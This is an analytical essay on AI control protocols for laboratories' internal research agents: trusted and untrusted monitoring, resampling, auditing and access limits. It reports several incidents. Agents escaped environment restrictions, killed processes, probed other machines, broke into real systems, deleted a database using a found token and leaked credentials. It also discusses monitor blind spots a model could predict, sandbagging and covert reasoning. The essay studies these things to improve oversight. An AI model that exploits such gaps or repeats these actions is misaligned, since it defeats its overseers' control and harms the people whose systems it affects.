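# Applying AI control protocols to internal research and engineering agents

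## Research agents inside AI laboratories and five ways of controlling them

AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to help build the next ones. An internal agent is an AI model that a laboratory runs on its own systems to do research or engineering with tools. It writes code, starts experiments, reads the results and changes software that other people and agents depend on. A control protocol is a set procedure meant to keep an AI system's work safe even if nobody trusts the system's intentions. Researchers first studied such protocols on short, artificial tasks. Laboratories now run agents on research that lasts for hours or days, and it is unclear whether the same procedures will work there or leave the agents useful enough to be worth running.

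The laboratories worry most about sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines this broadly as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Mistakes count as well as deliberate acts, since a model that corrupts the results of safety research does the same damage whether or not it was pursuing a dangerous goal. In February 2026 Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model its staff used most. It considered sabotage very unlikely from models that could not reliably do complex work and whose output people reviewed heavily, but highly plausible from models that routinely carried out significant technical work with very little oversight, much as senior employees do. Internal use has since moved somewhat closer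 to the second situation.

### A two-day task

Suppose an engineer gives an agent two days to improve a fine-tuning recipe. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, selected body of data. The recipe specifies which examples to use, their order, how strongly each one changes the model, and when training stops. The agent has access to the team's shared code repository, part of a computing cluster, and internal data that includes records of earlier training runs. Its two-sentence instructions amount to "raise the coding score and make nothing else worse".

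In the first hours, the agent reads the code and reruns the current recipe to get a baseline. It writes a filter that removes poor examples from the data, launches a dozen short training runs with different settings, and hands some of the analysis to subagents, which are other copies of the model working in parallel. Several runs crash overnight. The agent traces the fault to a configuration file that other teams also use, and edits it. On the second day, it puts the best settings into one longer run, writes up the results and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the repository. The engineer, who has spent most of the two days on something else, receives a two-page summary and a new recipe.

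That recipe could have many problems that the summary doesn't show. The filter may have removed the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Test questions may have ended up in the training data, in which case the higher score isn't evidence that the model improved. The edit to the configuration file may have turned off logging for everyone else on the cluster.

The task is invented, but it resembles the work that laboratories describe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The phases come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the field. In the two-day task, the engineer decides what to work on and the agent does nearly all the rest. OpenAI's counts of agent output show a similar split, with high-level planning a minimal fraction in both January and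 August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown markedly by August.

### How much of this work there is

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published its first regular figures on AI's role in its research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The two-day task is at this level. Anthropic found no area of its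 research at AL5.

The same disclosure allows a rough estimate of how many decisions an agent makes. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, running around the clock, each agent made about 45 decisions per hour. A two-day task would then contain roughly 2,000 decisions, any of which a control protocol might have to judge.

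Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats the ratio as a measure of how much work people delegate rather than of how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

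Both sets of figures are self-reported. More recent ones point the same way. In October, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported Anthropic's finding that agents' working hours had overtaken human working hours in March, and that by August the interactive agents under an employee's direction were working six times as many hours as the employee. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A protocol that requires more human approvals adds to that waiting time.

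On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided the nearest thing to an outside check, after its researchers had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI assistance explained most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The gain came largely from people using models as research assistants, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. So the unattended two-day task is, for now, the most advanced internal use and probably not a typical one.

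### The five measures

Trusted monitoring uses a weaker model, judged unlikely to be misaligned, to check the work of a stronger one. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the two-day task, an older and smaller model would read each command before it ran. If the agent began to edit the script that scores the recipe, the monitor could halt the run until the engineer had looked. The monitor is trusted partly because it is weak, but that weakness may also leave it unable to tell a clever data filter from a harmful one.

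Untrusted monitoring uses a model as capable as the agent, and no more trusted, as the monitor. A second copy of the agent's model might read the code, the training logs and the final summary, and report whether they are consistent. It should follow the technical argument as well as the agent can. But any flaw that training left in the agent is probably in the copy too, so the laboratory needs some way of checking the monitor.

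Laboratories already run monitors of one kind or the other. Mint reports that at Anthropic an online monitor checks every agent action on the main platform before execution, and a separate offline system reviews the record afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of its actions on one task, and can pause the session and alert the user. Neither account specifies whether the monitoring model is weaker than the agent or equal to it, so the two systems are hard to classify.

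Resampling means asking the agent for the same step again and comparing or replacing the answers. Say the agent's filter would delete 4,000 training examples. The laboratory returns the agent to the moment before it wrote the filter and asks five more times. If the other five filters all keep most of those examples, the first one should be checked more closely, or the laboratory can use one of the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related technique, in which staff resample models with targeted changes to the surroundings to work out why those models had misbehaved. A control protocol would instead use the repeated answers to decide what happens next.

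In action auditing, people review selected actions or results, before or after they take effect. The engineer might approve the agent's plan at the start, approve any training run above a certain size, and afterwards read the pull request and thirty randomly chosen steps from the log. How well this works depends heavily on what the engineer has to review. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's coding tool therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan once, before the agent acts, and can still step in later. A plan is quick to read, but it won't show unplanned actions the agent takes later, such as editing a configuration file.

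Affordance limits are restrictions on the tools, data, networks and permissions an agent can use. The agent in the example could be given a private copy of the repository, read-only access to the training data, a fixed amount of computing time, no internet access, and passwords that expire after 48 hours. In a May 2026 account of how it contains its agents, Anthropic distinguishes the model itself, the environment in which it runs, and the outside content it can reach. Affordance limits apply to the environment and to the agent's access to outside content. As part of its security work this year, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data. It explained that older methods of access control and monitoring "weren't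 built" for the scale its use of autonomous agents had reached.

A laboratory would normally combine several of these. Whatever the combination, it matters how much of the agents' activity is covered by at least one check. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations run by outside partners. It acknowledged that it had overlooked evaluations in its work on monitoring and containing internal agents. It said it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

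### From toy problems to research

A toy setting is a short, self-contained problem whose answer a program can check. For example, a model might write a function that converts dates from one format to another in an empty computing environment, and a set of tests then checks the function. The exercise takes minutes. Toy settings are useful because the experimenter can mix known harmful solutions in with honest ones, then count the misses (harmful actions that a check lets through) and the false stops (harmless actions that a check blocks).

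The first difference is that research tasks take longer. OpenAI observes that designers have tended to build safety controls around single actions, while long-running models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, and trained them specifically to do better.

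There is also no set of correct answers to check research against. If the new recipe raises the coding score by two points and makes the model slightly more long-winded, two competent engineers may disagree about whether it is an improvement. Measurements of agents' performance tend to avoid such cases. When OpenAI calculated how often its agents succeed, it used an AI classifier and excluded every session whose outcome was uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had reservations about its own estimate for Anthropic, because the underlying index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. The lack of correct answers is a serious problem for a monitor, because an odd choice in research may be sabotage, a mistake or a good idea.

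Internal agents also have access to things worth damaging, which a toy problem's environment lacks. Anthropic says that by February its staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and the safeguards on released models, both with and without a human operator. In the two-day task, the agent has access to the training data, the scoring script and a file that the whole cluster depends on, and it needs at least two of the three to do its job.

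The agent's actions also have lasting effects, whereas after a toy problem the experimenter deletes everything and starts again. OpenAI describes a case, close to the fine-tuning example, in which starting again was impossible. A model whose internal use the company later paused was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better training schedule. It had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it got past the restrictions on its environment and published them on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, which another company was testing on the same contest.

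Side effects like these are a particular problem for resampling. To resample a step, the laboratory must first restore the environment to its earlier state, which is hard when a training run has already used a day of computing time or other agents have since read a file. When OpenAI replayed earlier episodes to test new safeguards, it cautioned that the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because the company could not reconstruct the environment perfectly.

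Finally, a toy experiment usually involves one agent and one monitor, while the engineer's agent has subagents and shares a cluster with thousands of other agents, any of which may pick up its edited configuration file. A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time may miss the connection between an edit that looks harmless in one trajectory and an unexplained failure in another. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

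### Why safety and usefulness belong together

A protocol can avoid all misses by blocking every action, or all false stops by blocking nothing, so neither count is enough to judge it alone. A claim that a protocol is safe therefore needs to come with a figure for its usefulness, which is the amount of good work the agents deliver under the protocol as a share of what they would deliver without it. If they would have produced ten acceptable recipes in a month and now produce seven, usefulness is 70%.

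This balance depends heavily on the length of the task. If a monitor wrongly stops a fraction *f* of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, an honest agent has a (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of finishing a task of *n* such actions without a false stop. When *f* is one in a thousand, that chance is 98% for a toy problem of 20 actions but about 14% for the two-day task of 2,000. Real errors will cluster, so these figures are approximate, but a monitor that rarely interrupts toy problems can still interrupt most long tasks.

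Anthropic's monitor stops far less than that. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the rate for August as about one decision in 47,000. Even if every one of those blocks had been a mistake, around 96% of two-day tasks would have gone through without one. The low rate suggests that the monitor rarely interrupts useful work, but it is very little evidence of safety, because it could result either from well-behaved agents or from a monitor that misses many harmful actions. Telling these apart requires knowing how many harmful actions there were, which usually nobody knows outside a simplified test setting.

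The laboratories treat the balance as something to adjust during use. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a central tension between autonomy and oversight, because agents are valuable for their ability to work independently. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to cut unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". Establishing whether that condition holds requires reporting both usefulness and safety.

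### The evidence available

Evidence on how well the five measures work in long research projects comes from laboratories' accounts of their own deployments, studies of what research agents get right and wrong, and studies of how well people review work they did not do themselves. The studies give cleaner measurements, but usually on smaller tasks and in settings somewhat removed from a laboratory's real systems. The laboratories' accounts cover actual deployments, though the laboratories choose what to count and publish.

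In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that a survey of staff on their use of the model provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In informal polls described in the November assessment, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company as a whole had sped up by a factor of about two. According to Infobae, METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence.

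Outside reviewers do not fully solve this, because the laboratory still controls what they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The evaluators had also seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public version understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has said that it will go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access that Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes as comparable to that of Anthropic's own employees.

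## The case for monitoring whole tasks

The most hopeful view of control on long research tasks is that monitoring still works if the monitor judges whole trajectories instead of single actions. Its proponents accept that checking each command separately will miss harm that builds up over many commands. But a long task also gives the monitor more evidence, and a misaligned agent would have to avoid suspicion throughout the task.

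In the engineer's fine-tuning task, a monitor that reads one command at a time sees the agent delete 4,000 training examples, which is what a data filter is supposed to do. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can compare the deleted examples with the instruction to make nothing else worse, and check whether the agent measured refusals afterwards and mentioned the deletion in the two-page summary. An agent might innocently skip either step, but skipping both after deleting mostly refusal examples is good reason for the monitor to alert the engineer.

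Judging trajectories also requires fewer judgements. A monitor that reviewed the two-day task once an hour would make 48 judgements instead of about 2,000. With one false stop per thousand judgements, an honest agent's chance of finishing uninterrupted would rise from 14% to about 95%. An hour of research is harder to judge than one command, so the false-stop rate would probably be higher, but it would have to be about forty times higher to cancel the advantage. However, an hourly review may come too late to prevent damage.

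### OpenAI's pause and restart

OpenAI adopted trajectory monitoring after checks on individual actions were not enough to prevent unwanted behaviour by a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, was in limited internal use under monitoring when OpenAI saw the behaviour, which its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access to the model.

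OpenAI then turned the failures into new evaluations, reasoning that a test is most useful when its tasks are as varied and as long as the real ones. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made the model safer in actual use. OpenAI next added the trajectory monitor, which looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. When the monitor halts a session, it alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor had intervened.

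To test the new system, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its account on 20 July, several weeks after redeployment began, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

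The replay shows that a trajectory monitor can catch behaviour that earlier checks let through. It is much less clear how often it would catch something new, because OpenAI tested the monitor on known cases and gives no figures for catches or false stops. Two incidents the monitor missed were minor partly because the model's attempts failed, so they are less reassuring than that label suggests. In one, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command happened to time out. In the other, it explored other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees.

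The improvement in the weeks after redeployment is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had changed the model's training, its evaluations, the monitor and the users' controls, and any of these could explain it. The monitor's effectiveness also depends on the user, since a correct alarm has no effect if the user lets the session continue.

### The argument from repeated attempts

Anthropic makes a more general case in its August 2026 risk report, which covers its models up to 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an unreleased model slightly ahead of Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

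Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include undermining safety research, planting flaws in code or training data that would help a later misaligned model, and escaping the company's control altogether. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

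Monitoring is meant to reduce the last factor. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to act harmfully many times before causing a catastrophe, that monitoring would cover many of those acts and probably detect at least one, and that the company would then step in. In the two-day task, one bad recipe is unlikely to do lasting damage, because another team will soon replace it or notice that the new model no longer refuses dangerous requests. An agent that wanted to weaken future models would have to corrupt many recipes, giving monitors a chance to detect it each time.

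Some assumed numbers show how much this can achieve. Suppose that checks cover 80% of agent activity and that a monitor detects half of the harmful attempts it looks at. Each attempt then has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of detection and a 60% chance of escaping. With five independent attempts, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%.

So a mediocre monitor with sizeable gaps would still probably expose a persistent saboteur. The result depends heavily on the word "independent", though. If all five attempts fall in the same area, and there is an 80% chance that the monitoring covers that area, the figure becomes

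0.8 × (1 − 0.5^5) ≈ 78%.

Further attempts can't raise the chance of noticing sabotage above 80%, because one time in five nobody looks at any of them. A blind spot that applies to every attempt lowers the chance further. If the monitor is equally likely to recognise this kind of sabotage every time or never, the chance is 40% however often the agent tries.

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
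|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| All attempts fall in one area, covered or not | 40% | 78% | 80% |
| All fall in one area, and the monitor detects all or none | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Agents that run on the same model and do similar work will probably try similar things in similar places, so the lower rows deserve at least as much attention as the first. The column for a single attempt shows why Anthropic limits its argument to harm from internal use that the company could still reverse. Anthropic deals separately with irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and with diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly works below its ability across many safety-related tasks. Sandbagging may recur constantly, but it may not involve any single act that a monitor would flag.

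Even for reversible harm, a capable model might make fewer attempts than the argument needs. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that a model able to understand the consequences of failure may not act until it expects to succeed. There could then be a long period without incidents, followed by very few, better-prepared attempts. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow larger. Thezvi also doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If they look alike, the company could fail to treat a harmful act as a warning even after a monitor flags it.

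### How much the monitoring covers

Anthropic's monitoring coverage grew during 2026, although its published figures don't form a single series. In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the risk was very low but higher than for earlier models, and that it hoped to improve its internal monitoring coverage. The August report describes coverage as of mid-July, and thezvi reproduces details of Anthropic's main system for reviewing agents' work after it is done.

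Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, did the first reading. Opus 4.6 read the agents' outputs without the prompts. For most internal users, it read every output that included extended reasoning from the most common scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Elsewhere, it read 5% of the outputs that included extended reasoning and showed signs of tool use. Opus 4.8 read prompts and outputs together, so it saw much more of the trajectory. It read everything Opus 4.6 had flagged, 25% of the cases on common coding scaffolds in which a tool call might have a significant effect, and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. Both monitors were weaker than Model 2, so the arrangement is closer to trusted than to untrusted monitoring.

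These rates produce quite different results from the assumed 80%. With a 25% sample and a monitor that detects half of what it reads, the chance of detecting at least one of five independent attempts is 49%, and it takes 18 attempts for that chance to pass 90%. The flags from Opus 4.6 should improve on that. With a 0.2% sample and the same monitor, passing 90% takes about 2,300 attempts. Random sampling has an advantage over a fixed boundary because no agent can know which of its actions a monitor will read. Five attempts in the same sampled area therefore have five separate chances of being read.

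A monitoring system can read a harmful action without catching it. After the first reading, Anthropic uses a filter to remove common false alarms, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying actions for its researchers. In thezvi's reading of the test results, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discards most of the genuine cases. If the first reading catches 90% of harmful acts and the filter keeps 40% of those, the whole system catches 36%, so the assumption of 50% detection is not especially pessimistic.

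Researchers then read around 50 trajectories a week by hand. Anthropic can act only on what reaches these researchers or what another safeguard blocks automatically. It also has Opus 4.8 review pull requests, which is another chance to catch a bad recipe. But Opus 4.8 is also one of the monitors, so the two checks are likely to miss some of the same things.

By September, an online monitor was running a quick check on every action on Anthropic's main platform, rather than on only a sample. Outsiders still don't know how many harmful actions it misses or how much work happens outside that platform.

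Anthropic reports that its offline monitoring in July excluded some non-coding uses, though it kept logs of most of them. It also excluded steps in which an agent used no tools, reasoning that such steps cannot do harm. Thezvi objects that an agent may use those steps to plan or to try to persuade the user of something, and recommends giving every output some chance of review. Anthropic also sampled 0.02% of all traffic in July, but not consistently. It acknowledged that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps. If a model did so, its attempts to do harm would all fall in those gaps, and making more attempts would not make it more likely to be caught.

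Some gaps were mistakes rather than deliberate choices. The August report also discloses what thezvi's table of contents calls "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Another gap affected a safeguard separate from agent monitoring, the classifiers that stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, which shows that a company can be wrong about its own coverage for eleven months.

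### What a lack of evidence shows

Much of Anthropic's case rests on not having found the evidence it would expect if its models were dangerously misaligned. The strength of that case depends on how likely the monitoring was to find such evidence. Suppose someone initially puts a 10% chance on an internal model attempting sabotage, and the monitors then find nothing. That estimate should fall below 1% if the monitors had a 92% chance of noticing an attempt, but only to about 6% if they had a 40% chance.

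The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are the closest thing to a natural test. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office also complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Thezvi makes the same point against the risk report, asking "are you sure you would notice?"

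The incidents fell in an area that Anthropic had overlooked when it extended its monitoring, so they are poor evidence about how well the monitors work in the areas they cover, but much better evidence about coverage. The models broke into real systems on several occasions, and the repeated attempts didn't make detection more likely because all of them were in the same unmonitored area. This is the losing outcome of the 80% gamble in the second row of the table.

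In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic accepted that the models' actions were misaligned but described them as narrow in scope. The models pursued no goal beyond the exercises they had been given, none tried to coordinate with other agents, and some tried to stop the task. This is a reasonable point about motive, but it is less reassuring about monitoring, since the actions of a model trying to do lasting harm in the same place would also have gone unreviewed for months. When Anthropic reran one incident with changes that made it clearer the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

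For work that the monitors do read, Anthropic also relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they can't yet reason, plan and act against oversight without leaving traces. In its tests, the models were poor at reasoning without a readable record, at keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. METR (2026) describes in its June progress report how one of its researchers tested Anthropic's agent monitors from inside the company. The researcher found weaknesses but judged that current models would find them very hard to exploit, because their planning would be visible to the monitors.

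This is the best reason to expect trajectory monitoring to work at present. A single harmful command may look ordinary, but the hours of reasoning that led to it probably won't. But the evidence comes largely from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and underperform. Anthropic concedes that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that many of its other claims would fail if this claim were false. Even an honest record of the agent's reasoning is useful only if the monitor understands the research well enough to spot what is wrong.

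### METR's reviews and Anthropic's replies

METR has reviewed these reports since Anthropic's pilot. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but that some parts needed more analysis.

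By then, METR (2026) had reviewed two versions of that report, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public text into line with the later one. METR did the same in May with its criticisms of the automated research section, publishing an original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outside review seems to have had some influence on Anthropic's public claims.

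The argument from repeated attempts is in the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their assessment relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. A section heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the outcome as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

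Those two judgements are compatible. A reviewer can think today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, perhaps because they aren't capable or determined enough, without thinking that the monitoring argument proves it. But confidence based mainly on the models' present limits will weaken as the models improve, whereas a sound argument about monitoring would hold for longer.

METR had far more access for its review of a different part of the same report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automated research. Faster progress could weaken the last step in the monitoring argument, because a company that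 takes three months to find a problem may have trained and deployed another model by then.

Anthropic has responded to the doubts partly by lowering its confidence. In August it raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, although it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Thezvi found those arguments weaker than expected and leaned towards "medium". Nobody has precisely defined the boundaries between these labels, so the disagreement is easier to see in each side's premises than in their ratings.

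Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in mid-October that METR's researchers would have the employee-level access planned for outside evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before that arrangement and expect different terms in future. With that access, METR could measure coverage and misses directly instead of relying on Anthropic's description of them.

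## The case for limiting what agents can reach

Affordance limits, unlike monitoring, don't depend on a monitor recognising harmful work. An agent that cannot write to the cluster's shared configuration file cannot use it to turn off other teams' logging, whether deliberately, by mistake or because someone tricked it. The system that enforces the limit has to identify which agent is trying to change which file, but this requires no knowledge of fine-tuning.

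Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the chance that an agent fails from the damage a failure could do, which engineers call the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, but the possible damage has grown as agents have become more capable and gained more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic said its developers were more productive as a result.

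The argument for limits then takes one line. If *p* is the chance that an agent does something harmful and *H* is the worst harm within its reach,

expected harm ≤ *p* × *H*.

Nobody can measure well the probability *p* that a new model will misbehave. But a laboratory can lower *H*, the most harm an agent could do, without knowing *p*, by limiting what the agent can reach. If the limits hold, the harm can't exceed *H* even when the agent is certain to misbehave. For example, an agent with a budget of 200 hours of computing time can waste at most 200 hours.

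Limits are most valuable against a single irreversible act, where the argument from repeated attempts is weakest. A block on outbound traffic applies from the first attempt. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee unknowingly gave Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent private credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have prevented this.

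### Least privilege and separation of duties

The principles behind affordance limits are more than fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and user to "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes investigations easier, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. If only three agents can write to a folder, someone investigating a damaged file there only has to read those three agents' trajectories.

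Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation so that no one person or program can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder call their version separation of privilege and compare it to a lock with two keys. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists two-party approval among Anthropic's controls on access to model weights. In the two-day task, the agent could open a pull request, but somebody else would have to merge it. Another copy of the agent's model would be a poor choice for that role because it probably shares the agent's flaws.

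Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend starting from no access and adding permissions, rather than starting from full access and adding prohibitions. Mistakes in a list of permissions usually block something that somebody needs, so people report them and they get fixed, whereas ordinary use may never reveal a gap in a list of prohibitions. This matters more as agents improve. Anthropic has found that more capable models are better at reaching a goal by routes that nobody thought to prohibit.

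### What Anthropic changed from April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its systems. The work took priority over research where necessary, and some engineers moved temporarily to security. Most of it was done before the company discovered in July that its models had broken into outside systems.

Many of the changes apply to people as well as agents, including the default block on outbound traffic from the clusters and the cut in accounts with standing access, which remains in place even when nobody is using it. Anthropic also made internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a program can't obtain data merely by running inside the company's network. It tightened the isolated environments in which its workloads run, and retired old configurations and shared internal services. Saltzer and Schroeder had likewise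 advised minimizing mechanisms on which all users depend, and the configuration file in the two-day task is one.

For the most autonomous internal uses of agents, Anthropic relies on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or on auto mode, a setting of its coding tool in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of a person. At the end of August it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An automated review checks changes to infrastructure code before they merge, apparently whether a person or an agent wrote them.

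Anthropic has grouped weight security, sandboxing and AI-assisted code review as "blocking interventions", but they work in different ways. A sandbox's limits apply regardless of what the agent is trying to do. A classifier or automated reviewer has to judge the action or code and can get it wrong, so it is more like monitoring than an affordance limit.

The company-wide measures matter for agents because an agent can use any credential it finds, and so may exceed the permissions its user meant to give it. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* describes an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database and its backups. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that began searching for other credentials after a login error. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work,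 avoids this by keeping the user's credentials outside the agent's environment and issuing a token with narrower access for each session. The user or company can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access.

It is hard to tell how much protection the changes provide. Anthropic's description doesn't include how many accounts lost access or how often the outbound block has stopped an agent. According to ai.rud.is, the company designed its weight security against threats such as criminal groups and corporate spies, and explicitly left sophisticated insiders out of scope. An internal agent starts with some of an insider's access, so a misaligned and very capable one would resemble a sophisticated insider more than the threats the security was designed for.

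Limits can also fail because they are not set up as the laboratory believes. In the July incidents, a misconfiguration had left the evaluation environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found runs with internet access that its earlier search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. A company can therefore be as wrong about *H* as about its monitoring coverage. But limits are easier to test in advance than monitoring, since a forbidden connection either goes through or doesn't. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation.

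Even a correctly configured limit may permit more than its designers intended. Anthropic learned that data could leave Claude Cowork through an approved destination while the sandbox worked as designed. It now treats approving a destination as permitting the use of everything available there. The fault was in a proxy Anthropic had built itself, not in the widely used isolation software. Isolation can also hinder monitoring. Corporate security teams found that their usual software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting them retrieve logs afterwards, which doesn't provide live monitoring.

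### Permissions for the two-day task

The engineer could write down most of the fine-tuning agent's permissions in advance. An illustrative list would allow the agent to:

- read the shared repository and write to a private copy
- read the training data and save filtered versions in its own folder
- start training runs within a fixed computing budget
- run the scoring script without editing it
- launch subagents with no more access than its own
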